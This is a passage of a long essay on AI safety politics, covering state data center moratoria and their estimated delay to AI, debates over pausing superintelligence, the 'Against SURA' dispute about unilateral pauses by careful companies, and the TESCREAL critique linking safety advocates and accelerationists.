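Here s is the share of the world's new computing capacity that the state would have hosted that year, and D is how far AI would fall behind if nobody anywhere built a data center for a year. D is probably much less than a year, because existing data centers would keep running and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them. If D is one month, or about 730 hours, a delay of 5 to 10 hours means s is between 0.7% and 1.4%. That is plausible for a typical American state but too low for Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, so a ban there would delay AI longer.

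The estimate assumes that companies would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers this unrealistic, so he expects the true delay to be even shorter. Opponents of moratoria agree, including Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, who says that the infrastructure for AI "will be built somewhere". Scarce equipment makes relocation more likely, because a ban in New York might just free equipment for a project in Ohio. In April, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cited a forecast that almost half of the year's American data center projects would face delay or cancellation, partly because electrical equipment was in short supply.

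But relocation becomes harder as more places refuse data centers. Texas has been an obvious alternative for companies that New York turns away, and it has just elected a governor who promised a moratorium. Narayanan's figure is for one state acting alone, so it can't show what would happen if the largest states acted together.

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls to stop China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders bill contains both, so Masley's main objections are to state bans and the arguments people use for them. Yet Narayanan's estimate also casts some doubt on a national moratorium. If all 50 states imposed a one-year ban and each delayed AI by 5 to 10 hours, the total delay would be only 10 to 21 days. To delay AI much longer, a national moratorium would have to last many years, or the biggest states would have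 to add far more delay than the average state.

Masley also distinguishes between training AI models and running them for customers. He says companies train frontier AI at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local ban that has stopped any of them. Bans on other sites would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people but would not affect the dangerous training. He considers this a bad trade, because people who use AI can see how fast it is improving.

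This distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because the customers and their investors pay for the training. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A company in that position can't easily afford to turn customers away for lack of capacity. MacCarthy and Klaus also argue that AI stocks were falling before the November elections because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. If construction slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown voters caused.

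Relocation could also make AI harder to control. Frontier training now needs a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat, and Masley thinks it is lucky that governments can find them easily. If pressure led companies to scatter the computers among smaller buildings or move them abroad, they would be harder to find, which would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes that inspectors will one day monitor training under a treaty.

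### Joining the opposition

Advocates who accept that a local ban does little by itself may still want to campaign for one because it could lead to something better. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks the White House is taking a risk by relying so heavily on very limited regulation. If that strategy fails, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". Even if a moratorium would be a poor law, the threat of one can be useful if officials or companies fear it.

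Masley fears the opposite, that moratoria will use up the public's limited attention. He thinks voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the AI companies than one who wants to regulate frontier AI. A politician who has supported a ban can claim to have dealt with AI, and a law on frontier models may look unnecessary.

Events since March provide some evidence against this. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, so Sanders was not satisfied with his data center moratorium alone. Hochul signed New York's AI safety law seven months before her moratorium. However, both New York measures are fairly mild, and Congress hasn't passed either of Sanders's bills, so voters may still settle for the simpler policy.

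Other safety advocates worried in March that the Sanders bill would associate their cause with weak environmental arguments and left-wing politics. The industry's allies could then dismiss every later proposal to control computing power as more of the same. These advocates preferred to work with both parties towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Some hoped the bill would fail after making a pause respectable to discuss.

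Sanders's statements give some support to both his admirers and his critics. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* treats his fear of AI as sincere and recalls that in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, he warned President Reagan that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet. The findings in his bill include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. But when a reader complained that the essay had neglected these findings, its author replied that Sanders's public statement leads with jobs, electricity costs and the environment. Sanders's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from February, also begins with land, water and electricity bills.

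Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He cites the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who points out that environmental and labor groups have more lobbyists and voters, and will usually win when the partners disagree. Hashim noticed that Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" at the bill's launch to describe problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs, whereas Sanders talked at length about extinction. But Hashim doesn't reject the alliance, because he thinks advocates who rely only on expert proposals may get nothing.

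A junior partner can also lose its allies once they get what they want. The AI Now Institute supports a temporary national moratorium to give states and utility regulators time to write rules that protect residents. Under Hochul's order, New York is likewise using the year to write energy and environmental rules. She and President Trump both want companies to pay for the power they use. Once companies do, many local opponents will have what they wanted, and the companies will be free to build larger data centers and train more powerful AI in them.

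One of Transformer's readers thinks advocates could prevent this by earning more trust. He thinks people believe Sanders about extinction because he has also taken their concerns about bills and jobs seriously, and that safety advocates should make similar trades with the populist left. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has long deliberately excluded the public and should give up some control of its message. Advocates who join a local campaign might ask for something in return, such as a clause that keeps untested AI models out of the county. A county probably couldn't enforce such a clause, but it would make residents think about what an untested model is.

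These alliances are harder for people who like most other technology. Jeff Kaufman agrees with the opponents of data centers that AI should go slower, and he knows political movements need people with very different values. But he thinks some of their arguments reflect the same way of thinking that held back housing and nuclear power, and he doesn't want to encourage it. For now, he keeps objecting to arguments he thinks are wrong and tries to put more emphasis on where he and the other person agree.

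Masley is less torn. He thinks the claims about water are wrong and harmful to AI safety, because they encourage people to think AI is useless. Someone who believes a chatbot wastes energy on rubbish will find it hard to believe its successors could be dangerous. He also thinks advocates who ask the public to believe something as strange as AI causing human extinction need to be very careful with simple facts. He has worried about AI since 2016, and it pained him to hear a panelist ask whether effective altruists were just joining the bandwagon.

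His argument about honesty is a good reason not to repeat false claims, but not a reason to oppose a moratorium. An advocate could tell her neighbors that the data center would use less water than they think and still vote against it because she fears what companies will do with the computers. Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of spreads the misleading figures, and that nobody senior in the movement has asked him to stop correcting them. Ng's complaint that safety groups choose whichever message alarms people most could still be partly true, since a group can choose alarming messages that are also accurate.

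Masley and Kaufman risk losing potential allies by arguing with them about data centers' water use, which suggests that their fear of AI isn't hostility to technology in general.

### Hauser's charge

Some outsiders see the dispute among advocates as a sign of insincerity. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in The American Prospect, Hauser (2026) argues that people who truly expected a catastrophe would sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent it. Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the US executive branch. He compares such sacrifices to chemotherapy, which harms the patient's blood and muscles, and to those of the Russians who burned their own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army. In a real crisis, he writes, people want whatever solves the main problem, "almost regardless of the secondary effects".

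Some people who worry about AI share his suspicion. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* says that anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone but opposes a data center moratorium holds a confusing position. Another replies that there are many policies between a moratorium and cheering on the AI companies. A third suggests that the public sees a ban on data centers as a small step towards banning dangerous AI, so someone who rejects it because it won't achieve enough seems not to want the larger ban either.

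Hauser's comparisons hold only if the remedy works. Doctors give chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells, and a patient can refuse a useless drug without doubting that she has cancer. By Hauser's own standard, people in a crisis want measures that address the main problem, and if Masley is right, a ban in one state does not address it.

However, when the stakes are this high, a delay of only ten hours is a weak reason to refuse. Suppose an advocate believes that each extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ten hours would then reduce it by about 0.0011 percentage points. With more than eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 90,000 lives.

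Masley's two better reasons are that companies will build elsewhere, which could reduce the delay to almost nothing, and that the campaign could make good laws less likely. The second matters even if the effect is tiny. Suppose a law on frontier AI would also reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the ban lowered that law's chance of passing by a little more than 0.1 percentage points, it would cancel out the benefit of the ten-hour delay, while raising the chance by the same amount would double the benefit. Nobody can measure political effects this small, so advocates who share a fear of extinction can reasonably disagree about the ban.

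### Three explanations, and a fourth

Advocates might refuse to support a moratorium because they aren't strongly convinced of the danger, think a moratorium wouldn't work, or are loyal to the abundance agenda. Another possible reason, which Williams (2026) gives in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, is that the movement has become too close to the AI companies. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, similarly accused the traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development."

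It would help to separate these explanations to ask whether the advocate would support a construction ban that clearly slowed frontier AI, and whether they would support an equally effective pause that allowed construction to continue.

| Reason for refusing a local moratorium | A construction ban that worked | A pause that worked without stopping construction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak belief in the danger | Refuse | Refuse, if it cost much |
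| Judgment that the tool doesn't work | Support | Support |
| Loyalty to the abundance agenda | Refuse | Support |
| Closeness to AI companies | Refuse | Refuse |

Krueger's proposal comes close to the pause in the last column. He thinks a moratorium on data centers "isn't enough" and wants to control the chips instead. He and his colleagues propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Even if someone stole these chips or smuggled them abroad, they couldn't be used to train a more powerful system. Governments would also have to find and control existing training chips, which he says they could do for more than 99.9% of them. Hospitals and offices could keep using today's AI, and nobody would need to block the construction of buildings or power lines.

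Krueger wants an immediate international pause with no end date, so his doubts about data center moratoria can't come from weak belief in AI risk. According to a contributor to the LessWrong thread, Nate Soares also thinks people may as well stop building data centers but that it won't help much. Soares strongly believes in the risk too, so the best explanation for both men's doubts is that they consider moratoria too weak a tool.

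Masley's reasons are more mixed. His exception for a national moratorium suggests he would accept a construction ban if it worked. But he believes that most communities would choose to allow data centers if they understood the benefits and drawbacks, and he calls the politics of the backlash "disturbingly illiberal". He would probably hold these views even if he had never heard of Narayanan's estimate. They may make him more willing to believe that bans don't work, and he admits that all of his beliefs on the subject could come from wanting his two positions to fit together. He has worried about AI for a decade, and for much of that time people mostly scorned him for it, so weak belief in the risk is unlikely to explain his position on data centers.

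People with no loyalty to the abundance agenda also doubt that moratoria work, so this doubt need not come from a wish to protect housing reform. The socialist magazine Jacobin calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), and argues that the harder task is to give the public control over how AI develops. Brookings expects the bans to have little effect on the national expansion of data centers.

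Still, advocates may hold construction bans to a higher standard than other policies. Safety advocates supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though these laws probably won't delay frontier AI by even ten hours. They can fairly reply that the laws reduce risk indirectly, by making companies disclose dangers and plan for them. But an advocate who counts indirect benefits for a disclosure law should also count them for a moratorium, such as the pressure it puts on the White House to accept stronger rules. Someone who counts them only for laws that don't restrict construction is probably influenced by the abundance agenda.

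Hauser's charge is strongest against advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years. Krueger's plan needs new chips and the cooperation of several governments, and nobody has begun to carry it out, whereas towns can pass moratoria now. Advocates who reject moratoria while waiting for something better are betting that there is still time. Those with short timelines should either explain why they think there is or support the cruder moratoria, even if they make it harder to build other things.

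Better evidence would come from how advocates respond when the policy or the facts change. If Congress considered a national moratorium without the permanent local veto, advocates who object mainly to local vetoes should find it much easier to support. Those who object that bans miss the sites where companies train frontier AI should welcome a congressional ban limited to those dozen or so sites. If researchers showed that the state bans had delayed frontier training by months, people who had refused to support them only because they thought bans don't work should change their minds.

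A survey could test the explanations more widely by comparing advocates who give the same probability of extinction but differ on housing and permits. If supporters of abundance were much less willing to back a moratorium they agreed would work, loyalty to building would explain part of the refusal. Researchers could make the same comparison between advocates who work for, invest in or receive money from AI companies and those who don't. Without such a survey, Masley's and Krueger's writings are evidence of their own reasons but can't establish why the rest of the movement has been reluctant.

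## Whether the objection is to superintelligence now or for ever

Krueger wants a pause with no end date, which leaves open whether he expects it to be permanent. People who agree that AI is an exception can mean different things by that. Some think nobody should ever build superintelligence. Others want people to build it once they know how to make it safe, and still others want companies to build it now, but carefully.

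Someone who wants superintelligence later, once it is safe, is still a techno-optimist about where AI could lead. She may expect it to cure diseases and make people rich, much as Andreessen does. Someone who never wants it built either thinks nobody can make it safe or wouldn't want it even if they could. He can be just as keen on reactors and vaccines, but he rejects the invention from which many techno-optimists expect the most.

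### Never, later or now

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence later rather than never, although the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests otherwise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both work, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could guide the world through it, though such a team would take at least a generation to grow up.

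PauseAI, an international campaign group, also wants superintelligence to come later. It asks governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The statement that Steve Bannon signed sets similar conditions: broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe, and strong public support. People can sign it whether they look forward to those conditions being met or expect that they never will be.

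Stop AI, a protest group that began in California, demands a permanent ban. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, comes close to that position. He wants to give up on systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and to build "tool AI" instead, which he hopes can supply much of what people wanted from those systems.

Jack Despain Zhou, a writer, is uneasy about a superintelligence that works perfectly. This unease has nothing to do with extinction, and no safety research could remove it. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) recalls reading the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion to ask a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Buterin similarly worries that a friendly superintelligence would keep humans as pets.

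Many of the people who are building frontier AI carefully, or say they are, fear it. Jacob Coxon trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes his farewell note, where he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing his colleagues' views, and "could" may mean anything from a 1% risk to a 90% one.

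Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is harder to classify because in principle he wants superintelligence later, but he works at Anthropic, which is building towards it now. Speaking only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would delay superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe. But he doubts that rival countries will manage this, and he rejects the view that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign only for restraint.

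He also asks what would count as safe enough, a question anyone who says "later" has to answer. He distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping dangerous development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it meets a standard. He would like limits that apply afresh at each new level of capability and that can realistically be met. He complains that some campaigners want restraint even for a risk of 1% or less, or would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement. If nobody can meet the standard, the delay becomes permanent even though nobody has argued that it should be.

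Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks a pause may have to last decades because preventing an AI takeover is only one of the problems (*Wei Dai's Shortform*). People may also need to stop power from concentrating in a few hands, protect themselves from extremely persuasive AI, and understand consciousness so that they can treat AI systems decently. Philosophers have worked on consciousness for centuries, so a pause that lasts until they understand it could be very long.

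### Whether a pause would ever end

If a pause would last for ever, objecting to superintelligence now has the same practical effect as objecting to it for ever. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) makes this argument against pausing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, and to investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. On this view, progress looks exponential mainly because spending has grown so fast. A pause would scare investors off and bring on an "AI winter", a period when money and interest disappear, and restarting would be difficult. wolajacy also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies", from old age if not from something else.

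Katja Grace takes the opposite view in a list of her disagreements with people around her. She thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares those who worry about this to someone who is on fire and doesn't want her to put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She suspects the worriers of treating the present generation as much more capable of acting than any later one, and of making a huge sacrifice to keep the decision in its hands.

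History mostly supports her about "for ever". AI had winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and the field came back larger each time. In wolajacy's own account, Moore's law also continues during the pause. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million after 25 years, which many companies could afford without a flywheel of investment.

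Better algorithms make a restart even easier. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue group with 1% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in about four and a half years. Although he expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, it is why he thinks limits on chips might hold for a few years but doubts that they could hold for decades. Carlsmith fears that a pause would end too early and that the wrong people would end it, which is nearly the reverse of wolajacy's worry.

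But even a temporary pause can last for the rest of some people's lives. The United States eventually approved a new reactor after 34 years without one, but that hardly mattered to someone who was 60 when the gap began. And no law had to be repealed for past AI winters to end. Grace's confidence will be less reassuring to people who think, as Crawford does, that most inventive periods in history died out than to people who regard progress as almost unstoppable.

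Even if wolajacy is right that "never" is worse than a moderate risk, a pause may be worth it. Suppose never building superintelligence would be as bad as a 30% chance of extinction, building it now carries a 20% risk, and building it after a pause carries 5%. Let p be the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Pausing is better as long as

30p + 5(1 − p) < 20

which means p below 60%. The numbers are invented, but people who want superintelligence later can accept wolajacy's view of "never" and still want to stop. They only have to think that a pause would probably end.

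### What waiting costs people now alive

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is mistaken. In *Astronomical Waste* he counted all possible future people and found that safety mattered far more than speed. In his 2026 paper he counts only people who already exist, and leaves out everything he considers "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

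His simplest model supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately rather than never lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

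Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while research makes AI safer. Leaving out his refinements, another year's wait is worthwhile roughly when

f > m × (1 − P)

where P is the present risk of catastrophe, f is how far a year of research would reduce it, and m is the share of people who die each year of other causes. He derives m from the 40 years, which makes it 2.5%. If P is 20%, research must cut the risk by about two percentage points a year to justify waiting. If P is 1%, research can't cut it by enough, and the best time to launch is as soon as possible. Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch, because fast research soon finishes the job and slow research gives people little reason to wait for it. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

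The 2.5% figure makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 0.75% of people now die each year, which is the figure Carlsmith uses. At that rate, a 20% risk would have to fall by 0.6 points a year to justify waiting. In a long pause, the death rate among people now alive would rise towards 2.5% as they grew older. Carlsmith also considers civilization as a whole, which he supposes has a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI. He concludes that waiting is justified if AI risk falls by between 0.1 and one percentage point a year, and that researchers could quite easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

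In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then experiment on the real system. Some weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown. In many of these cases, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

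One of Bostrom's results supports people who want faster progress in everything but AI, because it implies that medical research can make postponing superintelligence less deadly. Suppose doctors became confident that they could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI and face a lower risk of death than they would in a ten-year wait today. Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials, which Coefficient Giving's growth fund aims to reform.

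In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The label fits Bostrom's advice to move fast at first better than his advice to pause near the end, which accelerationists don't usually call for. One reader of the paper's online version expected people to quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed and ignore how much the metaphor assumes away. Bostrom replied that he was isolating one element of a complicated question, and that he doesn't hold the paper's moral view all things considered. His preface to the online version says that he had planned to do the same calculation for the whole future of humanity, but that he might never finish it.

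The paper therefore can't establish when to build superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it can. But it is still awkward for anyone who defends a very long pause on behalf of people alive today. They would do better to appeal to future generations, or to argue that the risk is very high and that research reduces it slowly but steadily.

### Whether worried people should keep building

Bostrom's idea of pausing in the harbour depends on somebody being able to stop there. In a race between companies, a pause lasts only as long as the leader's head start. In autumn 2026, safety advocates fell out over whether people who fear superintelligence should help build such a head start.

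Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began the dispute with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a view he thought was spreading among effective altruists and people close to them. It holds that AI companies that take the danger seriously should stop, whatever their rivals do, and that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. It also holds that countries that see the danger should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

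Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's reasoning before attacking it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause, "Plan A", would be the best outcome, and he supports campaigning for it. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in "Plan C", which covers everything people might do without a worldwide pause. Under Plan C, a lot depends on whether the leading companies care about safety. He wants the careful ones to stay ahead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, use the time to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He argues that if the worried people leave now, they give up this chance for a slightly better chance of a global pause, and he doubts they would get even that.

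Buterin (2026), whose d/acc programme was meant to avoid this kind of race, replied in late November with *Contra Scott on SURA*. He calls Alexander one of his heroes and claims only medium confidence. He argues that *Against SURA* and a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur differ in tone but amount to the same plan, which is that we should build powerful AI first because it is dangerous and "we are the good guys".

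Buterin also uses one of Alexander's old essays to argue against him. In it, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks racing ahead because you trust yourself is the opposite of what Alexander stood for then. People on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right, so a good rule is one that would still make the world better if everybody followed it. He blames a shift in the San Francisco AI scene from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

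Alexander replies that he wants the same bargain as Buterin. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him at length as saying that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He opposes one side surrendering when bargaining fails. He hates war but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not want one country to disarm alone.

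This separates him from most accelerationists, who would reject a global pause if offered one. But Buterin is right that the two plans look alike until a pause is offered, because the companies buy the same chips and train the same models.

Ben Pace thinks Alexander has chosen the wrong comparisons. In one of Pace's examples, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia. In another, a company switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

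The two sets of analogies differ in whether victory by the better side is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian victory doesn't threaten everyone on Earth. A superintelligence might, whoever builds it, and then the deciding factor is how much the builders differ. Carlsmith illustrates this with made-up numbers for two countries.

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 50% risk of extinction if you win, 60% if the rival wins | 50% |
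| You hold back | 60% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Here, a country that mainly wants to survive should race only if its rival does, so both could settle on holding back. For a side that is sure to win the race, stopping first raises the risk by ten points if the rival carries on and lowers it by 40 points if the rival stops too. Stopping is then safer if it has more than a 20% chance of persuading the rival to follow. For a side with only an even chance of winning, that threshold falls to 10%. Alexander's case is strong if a company's example would persuade nobody, or if losing to its rivals would raise the risk by far more than ten points. Carlsmith adds that if everyone hurries to gain a lead they can later use to work on safety, the lead may not give them much time.

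Mowshowitz considers the dispute less important than either side does. He agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance lies in Plan C. But he thinks most of the actions in question help both plans, and that reasonable versions of stopping would probably improve even Plan C. For example, he is sure that people who resign and raise the alarm make a difference. Duncan, who is hostile to the movement, provides some evidence for this, since he guesses that many of his readers had recently heard of the danger because of Coxon's letter. Mowshowitz also presumes that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless there is a very good reason to continue. He thinks Alexander instead asks the people who want to stop to give the reasons.

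Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to safety work and products. The company would resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its teams and later adjust the terms to fit other companies and governments.

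A pause like this risks only part of a lead, so in Carlsmith's example it needs a much smaller chance of success to be worth trying. Irving also disputes the idea that companies would find it easier to promise that they will stop if others do. Such a promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, and companies seldom do that. His own plan has the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the others have followed before training resumes, but the company would make that judgement after it had stopped.

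Employees who stay at a careful company can sincerely believe that AI is an exception and that their leaving would make things worse. They then treat the exception as a rule that everyone should adopt, but that doesn't bind them until everyone does. Coxon and Pace treat it as binding on each person now. Irving's proposal gives careful companies a way to show how firmly they hold it by risking a loss they could recover. If a company has a lead and calls its own product a threat to humanity, but won't risk even a few months of that lead on a pause it could reverse, it is hard to distinguish from a company that simply wants to win.

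## What support for other technologies shows about ideology

People who want superintelligence later, once it is safe, often hope for much the same future as people who want it now. Critics such as Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru think this shared hope matters more than the disagreement about timing, so they put both camps in one movement. Some accelerationists instead class anyone who wants to wait as an opponent of technology. Safety advocates' support for reactors, vaccines and housing is some evidence for Torres and Gebru's view, but it is much better evidence against the accelerationists' view.

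### The argument in premises

Gebru and Torres began by asking about AI companies, not safety advocates. In the abstract of their 2024 paper in First Monday, they ask why so many researchers treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and they trace the values behind it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for the seven ideologies they think carried those values forward: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four all look forward to technology remaking humanity. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

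The claim that safety advocates and accelerationists belong in the same group comes mostly from Torres's essays. In the Truthdig essay on effective accelerationism (e/acc), Torres argues that many longtermists oppose government regulation of everything except AGI and other advanced technologies. Part of the evidence is how they describe themselves. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was a version of e/acc for everything but nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied that the term for this was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman at OpenAI, said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except attempts to build human-level AI. Torres concludes that doomers are accelerationists who make one exception.

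Torres doesn't lay the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. AI safety advocates want technology to transform humanity.
2. Accelerationists want the same transformation.
3. People who share a goal as large as this share an ideology.
4. The two camps' disagreement about AI's danger is only tactical.

If all four premises are true, the two camps hold versions of the same worldview. Each premise is true of some people, but the argument works only if all four are true of the same people.

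### What nuclear power and cryonics reveal

Some leading advocates want to transform humanity. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that keeping humanity as it is forever might squander most of its potential. In Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, someone asks Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI. He answers that enough people must survive to rebuild the population, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". That reason goes beyond wanting one's family to live.

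Shear's remark is much weaker evidence. "Everything except" AI is mostly things like reactors, medicines and homes, which people want for ordinary reasons. Gallup found in 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. Some of them want lower carbon emissions, others want cheap electricity or jobs, and presumably few want to become posthuman. Verdon, who founded e/acc, also thinks AGI is probably the best means to what he wants, so it is odd to call someone an accelerationist about everything except AI.

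A likelihood ratio measures how much a view reveals about the person who holds it. Here it is the share of transhumanists who hold the view divided by the share of other people who do. Anyone who learns that a person holds the view should update like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 5% of a group are transhumanists, so the odds that any one member is a transhumanist are 1 to 19.

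| What the person supports | Transhumanists who do | Others who do | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the person is a transhumanist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More housing | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 6.2% |
| Nuclear power | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Settling other planets | 90% | 30% | 3 | 13.6% |
| Genetic engineering for intelligence | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32.1% |
| Cryonics, by signing up for it | 10% | 0.05% | 200 | 91.3% |

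Learning that somebody supports nuclear power raises the chance only from 5% to 7.3%. Learning that they also support housing would raise it to 9% at most, because people who want more reactors often want more homes for the same reasons, so the second fact adds little. Support for ten more causes from the abundance agenda would not raise it much further.

Signing up for cryonics is stronger evidence of ideology, because hardly anyone does it without some unusual beliefs. A customer has to think that later medicine might repair a frozen brain, that the repaired person would still be her, and that death is an engineering problem. Only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up, and most transhumanists are not among them, so not signing up is almost no evidence against being a transhumanist. In the example, it lowers the chance that someone is a transhumanist from 5% to about 4.5%.

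Genetic engineering for intelligence falls in between. Most people who want it probably have some interest in improving on human nature, but Yudkowsky also wants it as a way to make AI safe. Of the technologies on his list, it best fits Gebru and Torres's view that transhumanism is a new form of eugenics. Defenders answer that twentieth-century eugenicists forced sterilisation on people, whereas transhumanists want to give people choices. Critics can reply that choosing to have more intelligent children still ranks people by intelligence, even if the state doesn't compel it.

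People's reasons for supporting space settlement reveal more about their ideology than the support itself, since somebody may want a base on Mars for science or national pride. Torres quotes an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that if future people will be well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, which creates a moral case for settling space. In his manifesto, Andreessen says Earth could easily hold 50 billion people, with far more once humanity settles other planets, as Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. An accelerationist and a longtermist do sound alike here, and critics would do better to cite space settlement than nuclear power.

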